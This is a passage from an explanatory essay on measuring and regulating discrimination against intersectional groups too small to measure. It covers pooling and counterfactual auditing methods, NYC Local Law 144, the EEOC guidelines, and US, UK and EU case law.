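However, the recruits have to resemble the people who would apply. Widows a lender finds through a charity may be poorer than widows who would apply on their own. The lender can calculate the recruits' chances of approval immediately by running its model on their profiles. But to learn the model's error rates, it has to lend to some people it would normally refuse and wait to see whether they repay.

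Records from other groups don't always make up for the missing ones. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) trained models on equal numbers of records from different groups and compared how well each model ranked black women by their likelihood of the outcome. In two datasets, black women differed enough from the other groups that a model trained on too few of their records might perform worse for them. This supports collecting data from black women specifically, since adding records from white women or black men might not help.

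A developer also needs to know when to stop collecting data. Himmelreich and colleagues imitated targeted collection by building ten models, the first with 10% of a group's records, the second with 20%, and so on up to all of them. They evaluated the group's treatment under each model. A lender could do the same with its own data, and if the result is still changing when it adds the last 20% of the records, it probably needs more. A lender with no records from a group can't use this procedure to decide how many to collect, but the procedure becomes useful once the first recruits arrive.

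Balashankar and Lees argue that developers shouldn't claim a model is fair until they have corrected such shortages, and that people have to intervene in data collection to do so. Their argument is reasonable, but they collected no new data, so their results don't show that following their ranking would make a model fairer.

### When there are too few people to find

If only four young widows in a country want a loan, a lender could find all of them and still have too few to test for unfair treatment.

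For groups like this, Balashankar and Lees say that "human intervention is advisable", but they don't explain what the person should do. A lender could send each young widow's application to a loan officer, who can ask about facts missing from her record, such as whether she missed payments in the months after her husband's death. No statistical test can confirm that the officer is fair to young widows either, because the officer gets as few of their applications as the model does. But the officer can write down the reasons for a refusal, which the applicant or a second reviewer can compare with the reasons given to people in similar circumstances.

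If a combination of attributes is possible but nobody has it at present, the lender has no application to review, but it can still examine how its lending rule would treat such a person. Similarity-based fairness makes most sense here, because its exact version applies to every pair of possible profiles, including profiles that nobody has. Balashankar and Lees use a metric that ignores protected attributes, so an imaginary young widow is at distance zero from a married man with the same finances and must have the same chance of a loan.

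The relaxed version used in the calculations loses this advantage. It limits the share of unfair pairs among people drawn at random from the population, so it doesn't constrain how a group with no members in that population would be treated. A lender's software could pass the relaxed test perfectly even if it would automatically refuse any young widow, as long as none had applied.

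## Can a statistical model or an imagined person stand in for missing people?

The example lender has no young widows among its 2,000 applicants, but suppose it has older widows and other people under 30. A statistician can use the results for those two groups to estimate how the lender would treat a young widow. Statisticians call this pooling and use it mainly for groups that have some members but too few to measure well.

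Suppose the lender approves 50% of all applicants, but only 45% of people under 30 and 45% of widows. A simple additive model subtracts 5 points for each attribute and predicts that the lender would approve 40% of young widows. If a few young widows then apply, a pooled estimate combines the prediction with their own approval rate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the standard formula:

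estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × model's prediction, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The sampling variance of the rate for a group of n members is σ²/n, where σ² is about 0.25 when approval rates are near 50%. τ is how far groups' true rates typically differ from the model's predictions. The statistician estimates τ from all the groups together, and in this example it is 10 percentage points.

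Now suppose the lender's software refuses every young widow. The pooled estimate would change as follows.

| Young widows who apply, all refused | Weight on their own rate | Estimated approval rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 4% | 38% | 19 points |
| 4 | 14% | 34% | 18 points |
| 10 | 29% | 29% | 17 points |
| 25 | 50% | 20% | 14 points |
| 100 | 80% | 8% | 9 points |

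When nobody in the group has applied, the estimate and its margin of error both come entirely from the model. The margin reflects only how far other groups differ from the model's predictions for them. After ten refusals, the estimate falls to 29%, with a range from 12% to 45%. That range excludes the true rate, which is zero. An exact interval based on the ten refusals alone would run from 0 to 31% and include it.

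A different model would give the empty group a different rate. A common method adds the same number of imaginary approvals and refusals to every group, which avoids dividing by zero and gives an empty group a rate of 50%. Nobody can tell from the lender's records whether 40% or 50% is closer. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, point out that a rate of 50% is rarely the highest or lowest of all the groups, so if the worst-treated group is empty, the measured gap between groups doesn't reflect its treatment.

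### How much does pooling help?

Pooling usually helps when a group has at least a few members. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. One sample had 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and sex had fewer than 25 members.

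Their method predicts each group's rate from its race, age and sex and from averages of its clinical records, such as earlier hospital visits. It also allows a separate adjustment for every combination, but a penalty shrinks adjustments that the data don't support. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own rate, and with a very large penalty it gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty by testing predictions on data they held back.

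They compared the results with rates in the full set of 73,988 admissions. Their method and two older forms of pooling were substantially more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The method's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower on average and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Without pooling, an auditor would need about 56% more records to narrow the intervals by 20%, which for the six Hispanic women over 80 means three or four more patients.

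Much of the benefit of a statistical model can come from the information it uses about each group. Kawano and colleagues tested phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 34 types of question, with an average of 27 sampled questions per type. When each type was estimated separately, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points. Pulling every estimate towards a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the statistical model also used how often earlier language models had answered each question correctly and which types of question belonged to the same benchmark.

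Kawano and colleagues suggest that their approach could also estimate performance on a type of question with no graded answers, if the evaluator has information about that type. An evaluator can often get this information, because the questions exist even if nobody has put them to the model. A lender with no young widows among its applicants doesn't know their incomes or debts, so it lacks the kind of information that made pooling work well for Kawano and colleagues.

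Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, apply pooling to a measure called differential fairness, which is based on the ratio between groups' rates. A system satisfies it at level ε if, for every outcome and every pair of groups,

e^(−ε) ≤ rate in one group / rate in the other ≤ e^ε.

The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Unlike the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues, ε gives a tiny group as much weight as a large one, so one badly estimated rate can determine its value. In the Adult census data, the smallest group by sex, nationality and race has five people.

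Foulds and colleagues use a hierarchical model in which a logistic regression predicts each group's rate from its attributes, but the group's own rate can differ from that prediction if its data justify it. They took 1% of the Adult data and measured how far each method's ε was from an estimate based on all of it. With raw rates, ε was off by 2.1 on average, which means misjudging the ratio by a factor of eight. With the hierarchical model, it was off by 0.34, or a factor of 1.4. On COMPAS, the criminal justice data, the error fell less, from 0.54 to 0.39.

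These results are encouraging, but nobody knows the true value, so Foulds and colleagues used the median of their own models' estimates as the benchmark. They also merged Native Americans into "other" in both datasets because there were so few. They say keeping the categories separate would probably have made their method look better by comparison. It would also have tested the method on some of the people who most need it.

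### Can pooling hide the harm an auditor is looking for?

Pooling improves estimates on average, but it can make them worse for a group that is unlike the others. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into 100 groups, and the additive prediction is exactly right for 99 of them. The remaining group is 25 young widows, who were all refused although their predicted approval rate was 40%. The average squared difference between true and predicted rates is 0.4²/100, or 0.0016, so τ is only 4 points. The widows' own results then get a weight of 14%, and the pooled estimate of their approval rate is 34%, with a range from 27% to 42%.

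If the lender approved 40% of young widows, the chance of 25 refusals in a row would be about three in a million. An auditor who looked at this group separately would have strong evidence of unfair treatment, even after correcting for 100 tests. The pooled estimate makes the lender look almost normal. Reporting each group's own results beside the pooled estimate would reveal the difference.

The loss matters because intersectional audits exist to find harms that race or sex alone doesn't explain. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of pooling, popular in health research, that adds up the effects of each attribute and treats whatever remains for a group as the effect of its particular combination. The smaller the group, the more the model shrinks that remainder towards zero. Evans and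 colleagues advise researchers to check whether the smallest groups all come from one minority, because the model would then give more conservative estimates for that minority than for everyone else.

*Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* notes that when a group has very few observations, its estimate tends towards the overall average and provides little information about the group. Pooling also links the errors in different groups' estimates. If the model's estimate of the effect of being young is wrong, its estimates for every young group will be wrong too. *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes a pooling method for medical models, but acknowledges this link and warns that "there is no substitute for better data".

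An auditor can test directly for harms specific to a combination of traits by checking whether adding combinations to the model improves its fit. Herlihy and colleagues did this for five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of black and white men and women. When they treated each recording as independent, they found evidence that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers. When the researchers averaged each speaker's results, the separate effects explained the differences well enough. They conclude that the data can't show a combined effect, though one may exist.

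A similar difficulty arises with hospital data. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines a model that predicts deaths across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The share of deaths that the model caught ranged from 33% to 100%, partly because some groups were tiny. Error rates also varied considerably among groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths, but in a group with only five deaths, one more missed death lowers the share caught by 20 percentage points. Pooling ought to remove the noise in these differences without hiding any that may reflect real harm.

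An additive model can be completely wrong about a group with no data. Suppose an auditor has no records of black women when testing the classifier that approves all black men and white women and refuses everyone else. Compared with white men, whose approval rate is zero, being black and being a woman each appear to add 100 points, so the model predicts a 200% approval rate for black women. A logistic model would keep the figure below 100%, but it would still predict almost certain approval for black women, when the classifier refuses them all.

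### What can separate audits of each attribute prove?

If some groups are too small to measure, an auditor might try to work out the largest possible disparity from the rates for each attribute separately. Suppose a lender approves women 80% as often as men, and black applicants 80% as often as white ones. If race and sex are unrelated both among all applicants and among approved ones, the ratios multiply, so black women's approval rate is 64% of white men's. The lender meets the four-fifths rule for each attribute but not for the combination. With ten such attributes, the worst-treated group's rate could be 11% of the best-treated group's.

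Molina and Loiseau prove a general version of this result. It requires the attributes to be independent both in the whole population and among the people who receive each decision, and they acknowledge that this almost never holds. The classifier that approves only black men and white women fails the second condition, because every man it approves is black and every woman it approves is white, even though race and sex are unrelated among its applicants. Both single-attribute ratios are 1, so multiplying them wrongly suggests perfect fairness.

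They therefore derive a bound that allows for related attributes. It covers all but a share δ of comparisons between groups, where larger groups come up more often. For the rest, the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates is at most

the sum of the largest log ratios for each attribute + 2√2 × s/√δ.

The number s measures how strongly the attributes are related, and is zero when the independence conditions hold. An auditor can estimate s fairly well because the error in the estimate depends on the total number of records, not the number in each group.

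The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as the auditor ignores fewer comparisons. If s is 0.1 and the auditor ignores 10% of comparisons, the added term allows a ratio 2.4 times as large as the attributes alone suggest. If the auditor ignores 1%, the ratio can be 17 times as large. A tiny group can fall entirely within the ignored share, and an empty group never appears in any comparison.

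Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on US census records of about 2.5 million people, using sets of eight protected attributes. Multiplying the single-attribute ratios gave estimates reasonably close to the true disparity on average, but Molina and Loiseau describe the bounds as "not very effective". They also propose measuring some attributes together, such as race and sex, whenever the data allow. This improved the estimates, and with enough data it leads to the true disparity. But they chose sets of attributes in which every combination included people with each decision, so no group was empty in the full data.

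### Can error rates borrow from other groups?

Error rates need even more data than approval rates, and in medicine, treatment can also distort them. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and treatment then saves the patient, the warning looks like a mistake. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) therefore uses error rates based on what would have happened without treatment. "Counterfactual" here refers to the treatment, not to a change in the patient's race or sex.

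The usual estimate of a group's false negative rate relies on untreated members of the group who had the bad outcome, and there may be only a handful. Wastvedt and colleagues rewrite the rate as

group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases).

The example lender refuses 300 of the 1,100 applicants who would repay, or 27.3%. Women are 60% of those 300 and 45.5% of the 1,100, so the refusal rate among women who would repay is 27.3% × 60/45.5, or 36%. Counting them directly gives the same rate.

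The new formula helps because a statistical model can estimate the two shares using patients from every group, though the formula itself adds no information. The model assumes that, given a patient's medical details, race doesn't help predict how the patient would fare without treatment. Simulations suggested that the method could tolerate some violations of this assumption. Outside records, even those without predictions or outcomes, can also help estimate how likely a patient with given medical details is to belong to each group.

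The researchers applied the method to a model that a Midwestern US health system used during the COVID-19 pandemic to help decide which patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. An earlier audit had grouped together all patients who were neither white nor black, including Asian and American Indian patients. The new method let the researchers analyse five racial and ethnic groups among 3,649 patients. Estimates for black patients became much more precise, although the data included only 11 black patients in the category the older estimate relied on.

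The new method helped least with the smallest group analyzed separately, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the total, or about 55 people. The older method estimated that the model missed 100% of their bad outcomes and couldn't calculate a margin of error. The new method gave a more believable estimate, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 100%. There were only 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so the researchers still had to combine them with Asian patients. The researchers had outside records from 8,449 people, but their procedure gave these records a weight of only 0.4% because the records predicted group membership poorly for the COVID-19 patients.

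Wastvedt and colleagues acknowledge that some groups are still too small for their method. The method could be misleading when a group is empty. If the hospital's data had no American Indian patients but the outside records did, the group's share of missed cases would be zero while its estimated share of all cases would not. The formula would then give a false negative rate of 0%, as if the model never missed anyone in that group.

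### What can a test with an imagined person show?

A lender can find out what its software would do with a young widow's application by writing one and running the software on it, without a statistical estimate. In the simplest version, an auditor takes a real applicant's file, changes one attribute such as sex or marital status, and compares the two decisions. If the software refuses every young widow, changing "married" to "widowed" in one approved young woman's file will turn the approval into a refusal.

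The résumé experiment that VoxDev described tested language models in a similar way, by varying the names on job applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for black women and black men differed by 0.68 points on average. If candidates' scores were spread evenly over 50 points, a gap of that size would change the result for about 1.4% of candidates at any cut-off. The average doesn't show which candidates would be affected. Names can also suggest age or social class, as well as race and gender.

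*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the unfairness score, which is the share of people whose predicted result changes when an auditor changes only their protected attribute. If changing sex reversed 40 of the example lender's 2,000 decisions, the score would be 2%. An auditor should also report the direction of the changes. If 20 people gain from being recorded as men and 20 lose, the approval rate stays the same even though the software treats 40 people differently because of their sex.

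Changing one attribute at a time may never produce a member of a group that is missing from the data. With 11 yes-or-no attributes, an applicant's file has 11 variants that differ from it in exactly one attribute, but 2,047 that differ in at least one. If the software mistreats only people with a rare combination of four attributes, and nobody in the data has even three of them, an auditor has to change at least two attributes at once to find the problem. Automated tests can try many combinations, but they have to start from applicants with a range of incomes and debts, because the software might mistreat young widows only when their income is low.

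These tests also can't measure error rates or calibration. An imagined widow will never repay or default, so the lender can learn whether it would refuse her but not whether the refusal would be a mistake.

### What else would have been different?

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes the idea of an imagined person further. It asks whether the decision about someone would have been different if that person had belonged to another group. Wang and colleagues give the definition as

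P(Ŷ if A had been a | X, A) = P(Ŷ if A had been b | X, A),

where A is the person's actual protected attribute, X is the rest of the profile, and a and b are any two values of the attribute. Wang and colleagues explain it with an applicant whose race or sex changes while everything else stays the same. But the definition relies on a causal model, a set of assumptions about which facts affect which others, and changing a person's sex in that model can also change facts that depend on it.

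Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and, according to the causal model, pay discrimination has reduced her income by $5,000. The lender's software ignores sex but raises the chance of approval by half a percentage point for each $1,000 of income. Changing only "woman" to "man" has no effect, so the software passes the simple test. In the causal model, she would have earned $45,000 as a man, and her chance of approval would have been 2.5 percentage points higher, so the software fails the test of counterfactual fairness.

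The auditor first uses the woman's file to infer facts about her that don't depend on sex, such as how her income compares with the model's prediction for a woman like her. The auditor then changes her sex in the model and, finally, recalculates her income and the lender's decision. This requires no second applicant and no group large enough to measure, but it requires the $5,000 figure. That figure depends on the causal assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person's income both as a woman and as a man.

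### Does it matter if the imagined person couldn't exist?

Changing one attribute in an application can make it describe a person who could not exist. For example, an auditor might change a married woman's status to "widowed" but leave her husband's salary in the household income. If the software's decision then changes, the cause might be this contradiction rather than widowhood.

Attributes such as race raise a deeper objection. Wastvedt and colleagues point out that racial categories are socially constructed labels, and they cite the criticism that treating race as an intrinsic quality plays down the structures that create racial inequality. If race has affected where a person grew up, went to school and worked, it isn't clear who the "same person" of another race would be. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that social identities take on their full meaning only in combination and in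 context. On this view, if someone changes "black" to "white" in a person's file and leaves everything else the same, the file describes someone whose life would have been unusual, or perhaps impossible.

A defender of the simple test can reply that it examines the software rather than the person. If two coherent files differ only in the applicant's recorded race and the software approves just one, race has affected the decision, even if no real person matches the second file. An employer or lender could hardly excuse the difference by saying that the second applicant was imaginary. The test is like checking the similarity rule on two people who are at distance zero under any metric that ignores race.

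This reply works when the test finds a difference, but finding no difference is less reassuring. Software can ignore the recorded race and still rely on a postcode or type of school closely related to race, and changing only the recorded race won't reveal that. A causal model can take the postcode into account, but the auditor then has to decide whether the person would have lived somewhere else if their race had been different. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about that and reach opposite conclusions about the same decision.

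A more cautious auditor can test only plausible changes and edit related facts together. For the young widow, that might mean removing the husband's salary and adding a survivor's pension. This makes the application believable, but if the software refuses it, the auditor has to test more versions to find out whether the cause was her marital status or her lower income.

### Do synthetic records fill the gap?

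A developer could also fill an empty group with synthetic records, which a computer generates to resemble real ones. But if the original data include no young widows, any synthetic ones will depend on the generator's assumptions about how age and widowhood combine. Gohar and Cheng mention ethical concerns about generating data for small groups.

Suppose a developer uses the additive model to generate records of 10,000 young widows, with an approval rate of 40%. An auditor who treated them as real applicants would calculate a margin of error of about one percentage point. The model's estimate for this group had a margin of error of 20 points, and generating more records can't reduce it because they all depend on the same assumptions.

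Synthetic applications are more useful for testing software, because the software makes real decisions about invented applicants. Software that refuses every young widow would refuse the first synthetic one. If it refused only those with low incomes, an auditor could find the cut-off, but couldn't tell from invented incomes how many real young widows would fall below it.

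## How do discrimination rules treat groups too small to measure?

A statistician can report that a group is too small to judge, but the people who write discrimination rules have to decide what happens to the group's members. Some rules leave small groups out of the calculations. Others let one person bring a claim without group statistics.

### Who falls below 2%?

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides every rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of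 the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate. As of July 2026, the department's page on the city's rules website, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the rule as adopted.

In an audit of 5,000 applicants, 2% is 100 people, so the auditor can leave out a group of 99. Suppose 150 applicants belong to one racial group, half of them women. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for the group as a whole, which makes up 3% of applicants, but can leave out the separate ratios for its men and women, who make up 1.5% each. If the city extended the audit to combinations of six yes-or-no attributes that each split the applicants evenly, each of the 64 groups would have about 78 members, and the auditor could leave out all of them.

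Sampling error alone doesn't justify exempting a group of 99. If a tool selected half of all other applicants and none of these 99, chance couldn't explain the gap. Even at a selection rate of 40% for the group, which is the four-fifths threshold, an ordinary statistical test would detect the difference about half the time. A percentage cutoff also exempts larger groups as the audit grows, even though their selection rates are easier to measure. The margins below assume a selection rate of 50%.

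| Applicants in the audit | Largest group the auditor can leave out | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 27 points |
| 5,000 | 99 | 8 points |
| 50,000 | 999 | 3 points |

The city's own worked examples show that the results can be erratic. In one example with 2,571 applicants, the only intersectional ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so there is a case for leaving it out, which the auditor could do.

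The other example has only 168 applicants, so the auditor must calculate ratios even for groups of four. The tool scores applicants, and the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men did, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, his group's 100% rate would have become the benchmark, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75.

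Leaving out a ratio conceals little, since anyone can calculate it from the published figures. The omission may also have little effect, because the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply, according to the city's FAQ, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An auditor can combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which makes small groups larger but could hide mistreatment at one employer.

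The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, also have a 2% threshold. They tell employers to look for adverse impact, which usually means a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's. Under EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), an employer should check for it at least annually for each group that makes up 2% or more of the local labor force or of the applicable workforce. New York's rule counts only people in the audit data. If a group has 60 of the 5,000 applicants but makes up 3% of the local labor force, a federal check would include it.

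The agencies' official commentary, EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, adds that employers must keep records for groups of every size, but it doesn't require them to compare combinations such as black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. The classifier that approves only black men and white women shows that this reasoning can fail. The commentary allows for such an extreme case, noting that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

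The commentary also gives a test for small numbers. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 black applicants, the rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 75%. If the employer had hired one more black applicant instead of a white one, the black rate would have been higher. The agencies consider enforcement inappropriate when one different choice would reverse the result, unless there is other evidence. One different choice would almost always reverse the result for a group of one, because selecting its only member would raise its rate from zero to 100%.

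When the numbers are small, EEOC (2024) allows evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and employs unusually few people from a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. This gives employers a reason to collect data, as does the pessimistic version of the minimum-standard test.

### Can someone sue as a black woman?

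Courts faced the problem of combined attributes long before computer scientists did. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five black women challenged a policy of laying off the most recently hired workers first. The company had hired no black women at the plant before 1964, so they were among the first to be laid off. But it had hired white women earlier, and the federal trial court took this as evidence against sex discrimination. It told the women to pursue a separate race discrimination claim alongside a case that black men had brought.

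The trial court refused to recognize black women as a separate class. It feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The number of intersectional groups does grow this way, but the plaintiffs were asking about only one combination. The appeals court rejected their claim because the law protects genuine seniority systems, and said it did not entirely accept the trial court's reasoning. Crenshaw made the case a central example in her 1989 work on intersectionality.

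In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a black woman complained that her employer had passed her over for promotion. The successful candidate was a black man, which undermined a claim based on race alone. A federal appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge hadn't considered race and sex together. It held that discrimination against black women can exist even if an employer treats black men and white women fairly.

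The decision left open how many attributes a person could combine. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), another federal court worried about creating a "many-headed Hydra" and allowed only one attribute in addition to the main one. This limit keeps the number of possible claims manageable, but it has no basis in how discrimination works. An employer who mistreats only older black women, a group defined by three attributes, can harm them as much as an employer who targets a group defined by two.

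The EU Court of Justice took a narrower view in *Parris* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, belonged to a pension scheme that would pay a survivor's pension to his partner only if they had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60. He turned 60 in 2006, and Irish law did not recognise same-sex civil partnerships until 2011.

| | Turned 60 before 2011 | Turned 60 later |
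|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual members | Could qualify | Could qualify |
| Gay members | Could not qualify | Could qualify |

The court considered each attribute separately. It found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation, because the same age limit applied to everyone and EU law did not oblige Ireland to recognise same-sex partnerships earlier or retroactively. It found no unlawful age discrimination, because EU law allows age limits in occupational pensions. It then held that combining the two attributes could not create discrimination that neither established alone. Unlike in the gerrymandering example, the disadvantage here would show in the separate averages, since fewer gay members than heterosexual ones could qualify. But the court accepted a separate legal answer for each attribute, and neither answer addressed why Parris in particular could never have met the condition.

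EU legislation has since moved away from *Parris* in one area, equal pay. The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive covers discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, and it set June 2026 as the deadline for national laws. But the directive doesn't require employers to collect data on those other grounds, so a worker may have a combined claim but no statistics to support it.

### Comparing someone with a person who isn't there

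If a firm has employed only one woman as a driver and dismisses her after an accident, there may be no man in the same position to compare her with. Section 13 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 deals with this by defining direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than the employer "treats or would treat others". The words "would treat" allow her to be compared with a hypothetical comparator, an imagined man who had the same kind of accident. Section 23 requires that there be no material difference between the circumstances of the two cases.

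The claimant still needs evidence of how the firm would have treated a man in the same position. In *Chief Constable of West Yorkshire v Vento* (2001), a case about a police officer's dismissal, an appeal tribunal approved looking at how the force had treated other officers in similar but not identical situations. For the driver, it might help to show that a male colleague who carelessly damaged stock got only a warning, even though he never had an accident. Tribunals can also consider remarks by managers, departures from written policy, statistics, and explanations that change over time. A manager's assurance that a man would have lost his job too is weaker evidence, because the manager has an interest in saying so.

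*Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003) shows the limits of such evidence. A female chief inspector in Northern Ireland lost the duty of appraising other officers after complaints about how she did it. Two male chief inspectors kept that duty, but nobody had complained about them. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the men were not true comparators and found too little evidence that a man with similar complaints against him would have kept the duty. One judge suggested that tribunals could often avoid arguing over comparators by first asking why the employer acted as it did.

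The Equality Act also divides the burden of proof. If the claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination occurred, the employer loses unless it proves otherwise. The Court of Appeal held in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007) that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment aren't enough by themselves to shift the burden to the employer. If software made the decision, rerunning it with only the applicant's sex changed could provide part of the missing evidence, though the same doubts apply about whether the altered file describes a plausible person.

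A hypothetical comparator can sometimes expose discrimination that group averages miss. Take the classifier that refuses all black women and approves all black men. A black woman it refused would have been approved as a black man, so she can argue that her sex made the difference. If the employer replies that it approves every white woman, that doesn't explain why it refused her.

British courts have been less willing to accept a comparison in which both attributes change at once. In *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), a tribunal had compared an Asian woman with a hypothetical white man, and the Court of Appeal faulted it for not examining the evidence on race and sex separately. Section 14 of the Equality Act would allow direct discrimination claims based on two characteristics together, but it was still not in force in April 2025, when the government asked for evidence on strengthening protection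 against combined discrimination.

### Does the law protect groups or persons?

The hypothetical comparator works for direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination, where a rule applied to everyone disadvantages some people, normally requires a group. In *Eweida v British Airways* (2010), an airline employee challenged a uniform policy that barred her from wearing a visible cross. There was no evidence that other Christian staff felt similarly disadvantaged. The Court of Appeal accepted that the affected group could be small but held that one person wasn't enough. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found that the UK had failed to protect her freedom to manifest her religion, a right that a person can hold alone.

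In the US, the main law on workplace discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination against "any individual". The Supreme Court relied on this wording in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. But many women die earlier than many men, and the court held that the department couldn't charge a woman more because of a generalization about her sex, even though the forecast was calibrated for women as a group.

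In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), four black employees sued after failing a written test that a state agency used to decide who could be considered for promotion. Overall, however, the agency had promoted black candidates at a higher rate than white ones.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
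| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The Uniform Guidelines would normally have discouraged federal enforcement here, because they direct agencies to look first at the result of the whole process, the "bottom line". The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a good bottom line doesn't defeat a claim by someone excluded by a discriminatory test. The promotions of 11 other black candidates therefore didn't defeat the claim of the four who failed.

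The dissenting justices objected that the majority had mixed two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which a person can prove without statistics. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disproportionately excludes one group and the employer can't justify it, whatever the intent. The dissenters argued that a disparate impact claim is by definition about a group, so the group's overall result should count. They had a point about the evidence, because the four employees could sue only because 48 black candidates had taken the test and passed at 68% of the white rate. If only one black candidate had taken it and failed, there would have been no meaningful disparity to prove. Under *Teal*, the right belongs to each individual, but a person from a very small group may still be unable to use it.

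The court again focused on individuals in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). It ruled unanimously that claims of disparate treatment must meet the same standard of evidence whether the plaintiff belongs to a majority or a minority group, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Some lower courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to also show background circumstances, for instance with statistics on how the employer treated people like them.

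### How has US policy changed since 2025?

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when it issued a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the opinion, in which the department argued that disparate impact should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The department also wanted plaintiffs to meet a "robust causality requirement" by showing that the practice itself caused the disparity. Proving this would be especially hard for small groups, whose disparities are already difficult to distinguish from chance.

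The Education Department followed in July by withdrawing its own disparate impact standard, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31. NT Lakis expects this change to have limited effect on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*).

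The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines too, which would remove its version of the 2% provision. The plan appears in a regulatory agenda that National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes as a statement of the agency's intent. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescission wouldn't repeal disparate impact itself. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue their employers. EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can issue binding Title VII regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues that the statute still matters for automated hiring. She calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing ways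 to hold employers accountable until Congress passes new laws.

For small groups, losing data could matter as much as a change in legal standards. Since 1966 the EEOC has required larger employers to report their workforce by race and sex each year, and has used the reports to guide enforcement. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). A group with three members at one company may have thousands across all the companies that report, so ending the requirement would remove one way to detect patterns that no single employer's records can show. New York's audit rule also takes its categories from the federal form, so the city may have to write its own definitions if the form is discontinued.
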